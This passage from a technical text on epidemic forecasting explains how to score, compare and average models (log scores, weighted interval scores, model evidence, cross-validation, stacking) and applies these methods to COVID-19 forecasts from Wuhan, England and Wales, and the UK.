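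Chatha and colleagues also averaged the seven models' predictions, weighted by their evidence. The average had a squared error of 0.0273 over the whole outbreak and 0.0320 in the second wave, and four of the seven models did better on both. The squared error of such a mixture always equals the weighted average of its members' errors, so it can never be lower than the best member's, and this result doesn't count against averaging. But the published errors are higher than the weights imply. Most of the weight is on the mutation and window models, so the errors should be about 0.026 and 0.027. The calculation may have used too few simulated outbreaks.

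The window and all-or-nothing models remain hard to separate by any method. In the window model, everyone can be reinfected, but only for about five days on average. In the all-or-nothing model, about 47% of people can be reinfected at any time. The two produce almost identical epidemics on Tristan da Cunha, because the virus spread so fast that many people were exposed again while they were still unprotected. Camacho and colleagues showed that the models would behave differently in a large population, so a forecast for a city would depend on a choice between them that cannot be made from the island's daily counts. Dates for each person's two attacks would help, because only the all-or-nothing model can explain reinfections by the same strain more than four to six weeks apart.

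## Testing on later data, and averaging models

When the existing counts can't distinguish between two models, as on Tristan da Cunha, a forecaster learns more by making forecasts and comparing them with what happens next. With past data, the forecaster fits the models to only the earlier part of a series, then forecasts the later part and scores the forecasts.

### Moving the forecast date forward

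A held-out test of this kind imitates what a forecaster does during an outbreak:

1. Choose a past date and fit every candidate model to the data up to that date.
2. Forecast as far ahead as the real forecast has to reach.
3. Score each forecast against what happened.
4. Move the date forward, refit the models and repeat.
5. Average each model's scores, separately for each forecast length.

The fits should use the published counts as they stood on each forecast date, because agencies revise them later. On 25 June 2020, for example, New Jersey added nearly 1,600 deaths in one day when it began to include probable COVID-19 cases. A test on the corrected series would leave out a problem that forecasters faced at the time.

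The test dates should also cover every phase of an epidemic. When Karami and colleagues compared Bayesian and frequentist fits of the same compartment models, the Bayesian fits tended to forecast better before the peak, and in real outbreaks the frequentist fits tended to forecast better after it.

*Evaluating forecasts from multiple models*, from the NFIDD training course on infectious disease forecasting, tests three models on one simulated outbreak, forecasting 14 days ahead from 16 dates a week apart. The models differ only in how the reproduction number changes: it drifts at random in the first, partly continues its recent trend in the second, and falls as susceptible people run out in the third. Their average errors, measured over the whole forecast distribution, were 13.8, 12.0 and 6.3 cases, respectively.

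The course points out that the third model's large lead is partly an illusion. Its designers added the loss of susceptible people because they had seen earlier forecasts overshoot the peak of this same outbreak. Later data no longer provide a fair test of a model once a forecaster has used them to design it.

### Scores and a naive baseline

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. It is a proper score, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The squared error between simulated and observed data is not a proper score.

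Calculating a log score requires the whole forecast distribution. Many COVID-19 forecasters published only a median and a set of intervals, and Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to score those. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y, 0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u, 0).$$

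The first term charges for width and the others for a miss. The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines K intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + 1/2}\left(\frac{|y - m|}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The interval score is in the units of the data, and lower is better. It is proper, as *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* notes. For a 95% interval, each death outside the interval adds as much to the score as 40 deaths of extra width. Suppose there are 100 deaths in week 9 of the five-week example. The plug-in interval of 28 to 60 scores 32 + 40 × 40 = 1,632, slightly worse than the 1,599 for the interval of 1 to 1,600.

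A score means little without a naive baseline to compare it with, such as a forecast that next week will repeat this week. If a detailed model can't beat that baseline, the added detail has not improved its forecasts. The five-week example allows three one-week-ahead forecasts, because the straight line needs two counts to set its level and growth. The table gives each median with its 95% interval.

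| Week | Actual deaths | Line | Curve | Repeat last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 76 (29 to 199) | 76 (9 to 676) | 40 |
| 4 | 88 | 115 (56 to 235) | 91 (18 to 453) | 64 |
| 5 | 104 | 154 (83 to 286) | 104 (33 to 326) | 88 |

The ranking depends on which score is used. The next table shows the WIS, calculated from the median and the 50% and 95% intervals. For a forecast without intervals, it shows the absolute error instead.

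| Score over weeks 3 to 5 | Line | Curve | Repeat last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total log score (higher is better) | −0.98 | −2.14 | |
| Average WIS (lower is better) | 16.5 | 16.2 | 21.3 |
| Average error of the median (lower is better) | 29.6 | 5.1 | 21.3 |

The line has the better log score, the two models tie on WIS, and the line's medians are less accurate than repeating last week's count. Three forecasts are too few for firm conclusions, but the comparison with the baseline shows a weakness in the line that its higher evidence does not.

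The scale used for scoring can also change which model ranks higher. Errors in deaths or cases are largest around the peak, so those weeks dominate an average. When NFIDD scored the logarithms of the counts instead, the random-drift model moved ahead of the one that continues the trend. Before seeing the results, a forecaster should choose a score and scale that suit the decision. A hospital planner cares about beds, so errors in counts are appropriate, while someone comparing small and large regions might prefer logarithms.

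### Why leave-one-out tests flatter models of time series

Forecasters often want to estimate a model's log score on new data without waiting for any. The *expected log predictive density* (ELPD) is the total log score that a fitted model would earn, on average, on a new data set from the same process. Nobody knows the true process, so the usual estimate leaves out each observation in turn and predicts it from all the others:

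$$\mathrm{ELPD}_{\mathrm{LOO}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln P(y_i \mid Y_{-i}),$$

where $Y_{-i}$ is the data without observation i. In the five-week example, this estimate is −0.11 for the line and 0.52 for the curve, so it favours the curve by 0.63. The curve predicts every one of the five weeks better.

Most of these predictions only fill gaps in the data, as in leave-one-out checks. When the curve predicts week 3 from the other four weeks, its 95% interval reaches a factor of 1.7 either side of the median. When it predicts week 3 from weeks 1 and 2 alone, the interval reaches a factor of 9, and for week 9 it reaches a factor of 38. Leave-one-out tests therefore miss the curve's most important fault for forecasting, which is its wide intervals for later weeks.

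Leave-one-out tests have weaknesses even when the order of the data doesn't matter. *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty* (2024) reports that they can select models that are larger than necessary and are unreliable for comparing similar or misspecified models. Forecasters usually compare models that are both similar and misspecified.

### Log evidence as a running total of forecasts

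Model evidence looks like a measure of fit to past data, but it is also the result of a forecasting test. By the product rule of probability, a model's probability for the whole series is its probability for the first count, times its probability for the second count given the first, and so on. In logarithms,

$$\ln P(Y \mid M) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, M).$$

Each term is the log score of a one-step-ahead forecast from the posterior predictive distribution at that date. The forecast of the first count uses only the prior. The table compares the line and the curve using these scores. The terms for weeks 1 and 2 cancel in the comparison because the flat priors on a and b make them the same for both models.

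| Week | Line's log score | Curve's log score | Curve minus line | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.27 | −1.04 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| 4 | −0.18 | −0.72 | −0.54 | −1.31 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.38 | +0.15 | −1.16 |

The final total is the log Bayes factor for the curve. In week 3 the two models had the same median, but the curve scored lower because its prior on c spread the forecast from 9 to 676 deaths. By week 5 the data had narrowed the plausible range of c enough for the curve to forecast better than the line, but its gain of 0.15 that week was far too small to offset its earlier loss of 1.31.

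### The dispute between evidence and cross-validation

People who choose models by evidence and people who choose them by cross-validation disagree mainly about whether those early losses should count. Cross-validation fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest. Leave-p-out cross-validation hides p observations, fits the model to the others, and averages the log scores over every possible set of p hidden observations. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that adding up these averages for every p from 1 to n, the number of observations, gives exactly the log evidence. For five counts, the sum covers 31 different hidden sets.

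Fong and Holmes's proof assumes that the order of the observations carries no information. Order does matter in an outbreak, so a forecaster should read the evidence as a sum over time. The result still shows why the evidence is sensitive to priors. Their sum includes a test in which the model has no data and predicts from its prior, and they calculate that a tenth of the terms use on average less than 5% of the data for fitting.

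In the five-week example, increasing the prior standard deviation of c from 0.5 to 5 raises the curve's loss over weeks 3 and 4 from 1.31 to 3.58. The curve's lead in week 5 barely changes, falling from 0.15 to 0.13.

Fong and Holmes suggest using the first 10% or 50% of the data only to fit the models, then scoring them on the rest. They simulated 100 points from a straight line and compared a constant, a line and a quadratic. With a very wide prior (a standard deviation of 100 on each coefficient after the first), the evidence favoured the constant over the true line by about 7 to 1. When the first 10% of the data was used only for fitting, the score favoured the true line under every prior they tried.

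Discarding early forecasts makes an unnecessary coefficient hard to detect. In the same experiment, with a sensible prior, the true line led the quadratic by 1.54 log units on the full evidence. With all the scores on the same scale, that lead fell to 1.13 when the first 10% of the data was used only to prepare the models, to 0.38 at 50% and to 0.16 at 90%. Once the quadratic has been fitted to enough data, its extra coefficient is close to zero and it predicts almost as well as the line.

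In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue against choosing models by evidence, because it measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas a user wants to know how well the fitted model will predict. A model with a vague prior can have low evidence but predict well once fitted, if the data quickly correct the prior. They report that when researchers use evidence to choose between neural network designs, it can be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data.

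They propose a *conditional* evidence that omits the early terms of the sum and keeps the later ones, much as Fong and Holmes do. Applied to week 5 alone, it favours the curve, but only by odds of 1.16 to 1. They also warn that evidence doesn't make it safe to search through many models. In one of their experiments, they used a neural network to set the centre of a model's prior and tuned the network to maximise the evidence. The resulting model fitted the data closely but made confident, poor predictions outside the data's range.

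*cross validation vs bayesian model comparison*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the early terms with simulated rolls of a 100-sided die. One model gives every face equal probability, and the other learns each face's frequency. When the die was fair, cross-validation eventually scored the two models almost equally, because the flexible model learned the right frequencies and then predicted as well as the fair-die model. The Bayesian evidence increasingly favoured the fair-die model, which had the right frequencies from the start. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the die is physically symmetrical, and so whether to expect the same behaviour in a new setting.

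Others have replied to Lotfi and colleagues more directly. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) points out that high evidence comes with mathematical guarantees about predictions on new data from the same source, and calls the debate "far from concluded". Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, agrees that the measures can disagree when data are scarce, and can even rank models in opposite orders. But he shows that omitting the early terms can fail as well. Conditional evidence still averages over a stretch of the learning process, so it can give a higher score to a model that did well during that stretch but now predicts worse. He notes that the measures agree when there is enough data.

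Epidemic forecasters usually work where evidence and its conditional version disagree, and neither measure quite suits them, because both add up scores for forecasts one step ahead. Given only the first three weeks of data, the line forecasts 201 deaths for week 5 (78 to 517) and the curve forecasts 112 (3 to 4,600). The line scores better by 0.44, but when both forecast week 5 from four weeks of data, the curve scores better by 0.15. A ministry that wants a forecast four weeks ahead needs scores at that distance. The five counts provide none, and the first would come with the count for week 6.

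Evidence is therefore most useful early, when there are almost no forecasts of the right length to score, if outside knowledge supports the priors. It also helps when the forecast depends on which mechanism is at work, because two mechanisms can predict equally well until conditions change. Once a forecaster has scored forecasts of the right length from many dates, those scores are a better guide to the next forecast than the evidence is.

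### Averaging the candidates

A forecaster who can't choose between models can combine them. *Bayesian model averaging* weights each model's forecast by its posterior probability:

$$P(y_{\text{new}} \mid Y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,P(y_{\text{new}} \mid Y, M_k), \qquad w_k = P(M_k \mid Y).$$

If the line and the curve start out equally plausible, the line gets a weight of 76% and the curve 24%. To simulate from the average, the forecaster picks the line 76% of the time and the curve otherwise, then draws a forecast from the chosen model. For week 9 this gives a median of about 520 deaths and a 95% interval from 4 to 1,400. The chance that deaths will be below week 5's count of 104 is almost zero under the line, 69% under the curve, and 16% under the average.

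Averaging also limits the damage from choosing the wrong model. The average gives every outcome at least 76% of the probability that the line gives it, and at least 24% of the probability that the curve does, so its log score in week 9 can't be more than 0.27 below the line's or 1.43 below the curve's. There is no such limit under squared error, which Chatha and colleagues used to judge their Tristan da Cunha average.

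The weights rarely stay balanced. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (2025) describes how, if one of the candidates is true, its weight approaches 100% as the data grow. This happens because a small but steady advantage multiplies the odds with each forecast. Suppose the curve forecast every later week better by 0.15, as it did in week 5. Its total score over all forecasts would match the line's after about eight more weeks. After 40 more weeks it would lead by 4.84, and its weight would be above 99%.

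As data accumulate, Bayesian averaging of two models usually shifts nearly all the weight to one of them. This is right if that model is true. If both are wrong, the average gradually becomes a single wrong model and loses the benefit of combining them. The weights can also be as overconfident as any other model probabilities.

*Stacking* avoids this by choosing the weights that make the combined forecast score best on held-out data:

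$$\max_{w}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,P(y_i \mid Y_{-i}, M_k), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Stacking weights are not probabilities that a model is true. In the fair-coin example, after 515 heads in 1,000 tosses, Bayesian model averaging puts almost all the weight on the model that gives heads a probability of 0.6. Stacking gives that model a weight of 57.5% and the 0.4 model the rest, so that the combined forecast matches the observed frequency of 0.515. As the tosses continue, the stacking weights settle near one half each, and the combined forecast approaches the correct probability of 0.5, even though neither model is correct.

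Stacking needs enough held-out forecasts to set the weights, and the five weekly counts in the example are too few. The weights also depend on the kind of forecast. Leave-one-out predictions give the curve a weight of 100%, because it predicts each week better than the line does, but the three one-week-ahead forecasts give the line 100%. The weights for an epidemic forecast should therefore come from forecasts of later data.

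### The COVID-19 forecast hubs

During the pandemic, many teams sent weekly forecasts in a common format to public collections called forecast hubs. Because teams made these forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, the hubs provided a rolling test on a scale that no single team could have managed. Teams typically submitted only medians and other quantiles, so the organisers could not calculate evidence or Bayesian weights and combined the forecasts by simpler rules.

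Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths in the United States, two of them naive baselines. The test covered 55 locations over 79 weeks from April 2020 and included more than 550,000 predictions. Accuracy varied greatly between individual models and over time. The *ensemble*, which combined all the eligible forecasts, was more consistent and did better overall than any model that contributed to it.

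The European hub gave similar results. Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, evaluated a year of forecasts for 32 countries, up to four weeks ahead, using the weighted interval score (WIS). The ensemble did better than 83% of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. Its case forecasts got worse at longer horizons, while its death forecasts stayed about equally good over all four weeks.

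The choice between mean and median mattered more for the hub's ensemble than how it weighted the models. At first, the organisers averaged each quantile across models, and a few outlying forecasts made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide. In July 2021 they switched to the median. When Sherratt and colleagues later tried several methods, the median did better than the mean, whether or not they weighted models by past performance.

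An ensemble may not beat the best single model. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, which fixed its evaluation plan in advance, found that the combined forecasts did well but did not clearly beat the best single models. It also used a baseline that repeated the previous week's count.

### MechBayes and the value of added detail

Hub rankings alone can't show whether detail helps, because the teams also differ in their data, their software and how often they correct forecasts by hand. MechBayes, a compartment model that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst entered in the US hub from May 2020, provides more direct evidence because its developers tested versions with parts removed.

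MechBayes is an SEIR model with extra compartments for people who die. Its infection rate and detection rate (another name for the reporting rate) drift at random from day to day. Many of its parameters can't be determined from cases and deaths, so the developers relied on strong priors from medical studies. They found that forecasts a few weeks ahead hardly depended on the starting value of the detection rate.

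In 23 weeks of real forecasts for the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the model's average error was 32.9 deaths, compared with 47.1 for the hub's baseline. Its 95% intervals contained the actual count 94.8% of the time, compared with 89.2% for the baseline's intervals. The gain over the baseline was largest when deaths were changing quickly and small when they were steady.

The developers then compared three versions on past data.

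| Version | Data | Detection rate | Average error (deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths only | deaths | fixed | 37.5 |
| Cases and deaths | cases and deaths | fixed | 134.7 |
| Full model | cases and deaths | varies over time | 27.9 |

Adding case counts to a model with a fixed detection rate made its forecasts more than three times worse. Testing expanded greatly in 2020, and with a fixed rate, the extra reported cases were counted as extra infections. Letting the rate vary added a series of unknown values but gave the lowest error. This is strong evidence for the added parameters, and it comes from forecasts rather than fit.

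The flexibility had a drawback, because the model projected its recent growth rate forward and an error in that rate made the forecast error grow exponentially. One four-week forecast for Florida in July 2020 was too high by 2,861 deaths. In a comparison of ten hub models over the same dates and places, MechBayes had the third-lowest average error, close behind the top two. All ten had a median error of about 15 deaths, so they differed mainly in the size of their errors on the hardest forecasts.

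### Weights that change during an epidemic

A model that forecasts well during rapid growth may do badly near the peak. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) therefore lets the models' weights change over time. It combines an SEIR model with a Hawkes process, which has no compartments and in which each recent case temporarily raises the expected number of new ones. Transmission drifts at random in both models.

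As each count arrives, their program records its probability under each model, then updates both posteriors. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole series would give the ordinary evidence, but the program weights the models by only the latest probability because preliminary simulations gave slightly better predictions that way. In the five-week example, this rule would give the curve a weight of 32% after week 3, 37% after week 4 and 54% after week 5, compared with 24% from the full evidence.

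The table shows the forecast errors for cases, as the square root of the average squared error.

| Epidemic | Forecast length | Hawkes | SEIR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, smooth changes | 21 days | 24.7 | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| Simulated, before a surge | 21 days | 15.0 | 16.5 | 15.7 |
| Simulated from a Hawkes process | 21 days | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Influenza in Ireland, 2024 | 14 weeks | 63.8 | 89.0 | 58.3 |
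| COVID-19 in Ireland, late 2020 | 3 weeks | 172.4 | 160.1 | 166.3 |

For influenza, Temfack and Wyse used an SEIR model in which immunity wears off. The model average did best on these data, with an error 9% below that of the Hawkes process, and it was never the worst of the three on any dataset. But its advantage was small or absent on the other datasets, and each comparison uses forecasts from a single date, so a rolling test could change the ranking. None of the forecasts predicted the simulated surge, because the earlier counts contained no sign of it.

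Weights based on the latest count also respond to noise. One unusual day can move most of the weight from one model to the other, and success at predicting tomorrow is weak evidence of accuracy three weeks ahead. A longer window would make the weights steadier but slower to adjust when the epidemic changes. The forecaster can choose the window's length like any other setting, by comparing forecasts made on many past dates for the number of days ahead that matters.

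## Adding detail to COVID-19 models: three cases

The MechBayes team could score months of past forecasts before deciding how much detail their model needed. Most COVID-19 modellers had a much shorter record and relied on AIC, model evidence or free energy. Later events make it possible to judge three such decisions, about Wuhan, about England and Wales, and about the United Kingdom.

### Wuhan: a simple model for a short series

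When China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, modellers had only a few weeks of confirmed cases. According to *Determining an effective short term COVID-19 prediction model in ASEAN countries*, their estimates of the basic reproduction number ranged from 2 to 6, their predicted peaks from mid-February to late March, and their expected number of infections from 50,000 to millions.

In *Why is it difficult to accurately predict the COVID-19 epidemic?*, Roda, Varughese and colleagues (2020) concluded that the main reason was non-identifiable parameters. When they fitted SIR and SEIR models to Wuhan's confirmed cases, AIC strongly favoured SIR. Hackenberger (2020) explains their argument in *From apparent to true* using two parameters, the transmission rate and the reporting rate.

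Suppose a city of 11 million people has confirmed 20,000 cases. If a fifth of all infections were confirmed, 100,000 people have caught the virus and almost everyone is still susceptible. If only one infection in 200 was confirmed, 4 million people have caught it, and the epidemic will soon slow down by itself. The second scenario needs a higher transmission rate to produce the same recent growth, but we can't rule it out from the counts alone.

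An exposed stage adds another unknown to this problem. While nearly everyone is susceptible, cases in an SEIR model grow at a daily rate r that satisfies

$$(r + a)(r + \gamma) = a\beta.$$

With an infectious time of seven days, a growth rate r of 0.14 per day is consistent with an infection rate β of 0.28 without an exposed stage, 0.36 with an exposed stage of two days, and 0.48 with one of five days. The early counts determine r but give almost no reason to prefer one of these combinations.

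AIC adds a 2-point penalty for each extra parameter, and lower scores are better. An SEIR model with an extremely short exposed stage behaves like an SIR model, so the best SEIR fit can't be worse than the best SIR fit, and the SIR model's AIC can be lower by at most 2 points per extra parameter. The gap can be larger only if the modellers restricted the exposed stage to realistic lengths or the fitting program missed the best fit. The comparison therefore shows that the confirmed cases did not justify estimating an incubation period, but not that a model without one forecasts better after a lockdown.

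Hackenberger writes that the team's Bayesian sampling method overcomes the identifiability problem. A good sampler finds all the parameter combinations that fit the data, but a forecast that depends on the reporting rate still depends on the prior for that rate.

Other modellers made the same choice for similar reasons. *Early Prediction of the 2019 Novel Coronavirus Outbreak in the Mainland China* uses an SIR model with only an infection rate and a removal rate, because less than two weeks of reliable data were available. The paper first checks that the model can reproduce the 2003 SARS epidemic. Testing on a similar past outbreak is a sensible substitute when there is too little data on the current one to hold any back, although it can't show how the new disease differs.

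Transmission in Wuhan was also changing quickly. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* cites an estimate that the average number of people each case infected fell from 2.35 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.77) on 16 January to 1.05 (0.41 to 2.39) on 31 January. The intervals overlap widely, so even this large fall was uncertain. An SIR or SEIR model with constant rates can't represent it. Roda and colleagues modelled the stricter quarantine after 7 February and the possibility of a second outbreak after people returned to work. Cases fell to almost none in March, and no large second wave followed when the city reopened in April. That outcome depended heavily on control measures, and the January counts gave very little information about them under either model.

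### England and Wales: 46 parameters and seven weeks of deaths

Li and colleagues' model of England and Wales was at the opposite extreme, with 128 compartments. They used deaths outside care homes with COVID-19 mentioned on the death certificate, divided into sixteen age bands. They fitted the model to the seven weeks from 6 March to 24 April 2020 and kept the three weeks to 15 May to test its forecasts. They therefore had at most 112 weekly counts, many of them zero or very small, from which to estimate 46 parameters.

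| What the parameters describe | Number |
|---|---|
| Susceptibility to infection in each age band | 16 |
| Activity remaining under lockdown in each age band | 16 |
| Rates of progress through the disease stages | 5 |
| Infectiousness late in the illness | 1 |
| Date and speed of the lockdown | 2 |
| Infections at the start | 6 |

Because deaths alone don't show how many people caught the virus, the team fixed the share of infections that stay mild, and the fatality rate among the rest, at estimates from Italy. They used fairly tight priors for the rates of progress, with standard deviations of 10% of the mean, and wider priors for susceptibility and lockdown activity.

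**Contact matrices.** The team compared three contact matrices. Two came from the same European survey of who meets whom, which different researchers had processed in their own ways. The third assumed that people meet at random regardless of age. The two survey matrices differed by about 3 units of log evidence, or odds of 20 to 1, and random mixing trailed by about 8, or odds of 3,000 to 1.

A difference of 8 units is "decisive" on Jeffreys's scale, but Li and colleagues called it a mild effect for such a crude assumption. Their caution is reasonable because their likelihood assumes that everyone within an age band behaves independently, and they expected it to understate the scatter in real deaths. If the true standard deviation of the counts were twice what the model assumes, differences in fit would shrink to about a quarter, so 8 units would become about 2.

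The three versions also forecast almost the same deaths. The model multiplies each age band's contacts by its susceptibility, so if one matrix gives people over 75 half as many contacts as another, doubling their susceptibility largely makes up the difference. Older people have many more contacts under random mixing than in the surveys, and their fitted susceptibility was correspondingly lower. But changing susceptibility can't make people mix mainly with their own age group, and this difference showed up in the evidence. The models differed about as much in average log-likelihood over the posterior as in evidence, so the gaps in evidence came from fit rather than the Occam penalty.

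All three versions left out the easing of lockdown and assumed that contacts stayed at their lockdown level. They fitted the first seven weeks well but forecast too few deaths for the next three weeks. Averaging the forecasts would not have helped, because all three were too low.

Li and colleagues then added one parameter, r, to the version with one of the survey matrices. It lets people's activity rise steadily after the lockdown takes hold. If activity in an age band falls to a fraction $a^F$ of normal, it reaches

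$$a^F + r\,(1 - a^F)$$

by the end of the ten weeks. With both $a^F$ and r at 0.2, the centres of their priors, activity rises from 20% to 36% of normal. Contacts depend on the activity of both people, so they rise from 4% to 13% of normal, more than threefold. The forecast became wider and moved up towards the actual deaths, yet the evidence hardly changed.

Seven weeks of deaths contained almost no information about r because of the delay between infection and death. The prior mean times in the model's five disease stages add up to 23 days from infection to death, so deaths around 24 April came mostly from infections around 1 April. In the model, the lockdown finished taking effect around 29 March, so only about 3 of the 47 days of easing had passed by 1 April. Deaths on 15 May came mostly from infections around 22 April, about halfway through the easing, so r strongly affected the forecast.

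The better forecast thus came from the prior and from the assumed shape of the easing, which the team based on Google's records of people's activity. This is only one forecast for one epidemic, and the modellers designed the parameter after the event. The government didn't relax the main restrictions until mid-May, too late to affect these deaths. The parameter probably represents people gradually going out more, but it could also reflect other reasons why deaths fell slowly, such as infections caught in hospital.

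Li and colleagues refitted the model to eight, nine and ten weeks of data. Most parameters barely changed, but the posterior for r shifted towards larger values and differed considerably between nine and ten weeks. If the assumed shape of the easing were right, an extra week of data should mostly have narrowed the posterior. They saw this as a possible tendency to overfit and attributed it mainly to their assumption that activity rises in a straight line.

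They named two other possible causes. One was the understated scatter, and the other was that the likelihood didn't account for deaths that doctors may have failed to attribute to COVID-19 early in the epidemic. They suggested adding a parameter for extra scatter, which would widen the intervals. They had also chosen the prior means for the initial infections after preliminary runs, so that the model roughly matched the first weeks of deaths. This uses some of the data twice, though it probably raised the evidence by a similar amount for every version of the model.

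### Dynamic causal modelling: pruning and extending by free energy

Friston and colleagues used free energy to decide how much detail to include and changed the model as data arrived. Their original model describes each person by location, infection, symptoms and test status. Each of these has four levels, such as home, work, critical care and morgue for location, so there are 256 possible combinations. The probability of moving between levels can depend on the state of the whole epidemic. For example, a person without symptoms leaves home on a given day with probability

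$$\theta_{\text{out}}\,(1 - p)^{\theta_{\text{sde}}},$$

where p is the share of the population that is infected. If $\theta_{\text{out}}$ is one third and $\theta_{\text{sde}}$ is 30, this probability falls from 33% when nobody is infected to 18% when 2% of people are. The model therefore forecasts people's reactions as well as the spread of the virus.

By November 2020 the British version had 37 parameters. Friston, Flandin and Razi (2020) list them with their priors in *Dynamic causal modelling of mitigated epidemiological outcomes*. They fitted the model to ten series of data, including deaths, infection surveys and car use. Three years later it had 60 parameters.

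To prune such a model, the group uses Bayesian model reduction, which scores smaller versions of the model without refitting them. Removing a parameter means fixing it at one value, often zero. If the other priors stay the same, the Bayes factor for removing it equals its posterior density at that value divided by its prior density there. In the five-week example, the posterior density of c at zero is 2.55 and the prior density is 0.80, so the Bayes factor for the straight line, the model without c, is 3.19.

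The same approach can justify extending a model. The group compared models in which people's behaviour responded to different things, such as the number of infections or deaths. They would model mask wearing separately from social distancing only if doing so raised the free energy.

This method needs an accurate posterior, and the group acknowledged that theirs was too narrow. When they plotted forecasts, they multiplied its standard deviations by eight so that the 90% intervals contained about 90% of past data. Widening the plotted intervals does not correct the free energy used to rank the models. If the posterior for c were eight times too narrow, the calculation above would favour keeping c by more than 10²⁸ to 1, instead of removing it by 3 to 1.

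### Varied exposure and susceptibility

Ordinary SEIR models treat everyone in a group as equally likely to meet, catch and pass on the virus. In mid-2020 the research group tested this assumption using daily cases and deaths from ten countries up to 15 June. Bayesian model comparison overwhelmingly favoured models in which some people were never exposed, some did not become infected when exposed, and some did not infect others.

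This finding has a large effect on forecasts. If R₀ is 2.5 and the virus can reach everyone, infections start to fall without restrictions once 60% of people are immune. If the virus can reach only half the population and early growth is the same, infections start to fall once 30% of people are immune (60% of that half). The best model of the British data therefore forecast a small second wave, peaking at 31 deaths a day (95% interval 24 to 37), compared with 998 in the first wave. But the United Kingdom recorded more than 1,000 deaths a day in January 2021.

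People differ in exposure and susceptibility, so the comparison may well have been right to reject the uniform model. But the forecast depended on how much of the fall in deaths came from immunity and how much from lockdown, and both acted in the same weeks. The modellers reported that the size of the second wave depended strongly on how fast immunity faded and how well contact tracing worked. An interval only 13 deaths wide did not reflect that uncertainty.

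### The winter of 2020

In early November 2020 the group forecast that deaths would peak at about 200 a day on 8 November. They later reported that the weekly average had peaked at 398 on 9 November, so the forecast was one day early and predicted about half the actual number of deaths. They contrasted this with a Cambridge group's forecast, made on 11 November, that deaths would keep rising and reach between 380 and 610 a day on 21 November.

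But this comparison used data from 20 November, one day before the date the Cambridge forecast was for. Counts by date of death are usually incomplete for the most recent days, so deaths can appear to be falling when they are not. The apparent peak therefore gave only weak support to either forecast. The report also repeated the group's earlier claim that choosing models by Bayesian model evidence prevents overfitting.

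In an epilogue to the journal version of the work, *Dynamic causal modelling of COVID-19 and its mitigations*, Friston, Flandin and Razi (2022) answered "yes and no" to whether the model had proved useful. It had done well until November 2020 but failed to predict the second wave after the alpha variant emerged. The November model could not represent an increase in transmission risk. Once the new data arrived, versions that let transmission fluctuate had higher model evidence, and the group adopted them.

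### Forecasts for a year ahead

From 2021, Cam Bowie, a retired researcher, and Friston published year-long forecasts and checked them afterwards. *A twelve-month projection to September 2022 of the Covid-19 epidemic* (Bowie and Friston, 2021) assumed that Britain would take no public health measures except vaccination. *Using a Dynamic Causal Model to validate previous predictions* (Bowie and Friston, 2023) reported that this forecast had been too low and made a new one. *A follow up report validating long term predictions of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Bowie and Friston, 2024) found that the new forecast had been too high.

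| Forecast made | Infections | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 43% too low | 31% too low | 20% too low |
| October 2022 | 3 times the actual figure | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| November 2023 | 8% too low at the winter peak | 22% too high | 7% too high |

The figures for October 2022 make the forecast look better than it was, because they compare totals since February 2020. The model expected 120,000 more deaths in the year to October 2023, for a total of about 331,000. The recorded total was about 230,000. If the model's starting total was right, only about 20,000 people died in that year, and the forecast was about six times the actual number. The model also expected 800,000 more hospital admissions in that year, nearly as many as the 863,000 that hospitals had recorded since the pandemic began.

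The modellers attributed each error to a change in conditions. In the first year, the Omicron variants arrived and the government dropped most restrictions. The model then estimated that the virus spread more easily and that the share of people leaving home each day had risen from 33% to 58%. It carried these conditions forward and forecast a huge winter wave. The wave did not come, which the modellers explained by less infectious variants, longer-lasting immunity and less movement. The lower movement is hard to check because Google stopped publishing its mobility data in October 2022, so it is mostly the model's own estimate.

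The forecast of November 2023 was much better, but it depended on a small choice about one parameter. Bowie and Friston report in *Dynamic causal models in infectious disease epidemiology* (2025) that the model lowered its parameter for the effectiveness of testing and contact tracing from 0.29 to 0.25 on 1 October 2023. With this change, it forecast 14,940 registered deaths, and the actual number was 14,023. Without it, the forecast would have been 9,857, which is 30% too low.

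The model also gave narrow but conflicting estimates of the incubation period. With a prior centred on 4 days, the posterior interval was 2.1 to 2.2 days. With a prior centred on 6.5 days, taken from a review of published studies, it was 4.9 to 5.2 days. Each estimate was well below the centre of its prior. The parameter was probably compensating for an error elsewhere in the model. The modellers noted that the older priors maximised the evidence, even though they led to an incubation period of about two days.

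### Testing the final model on earlier data

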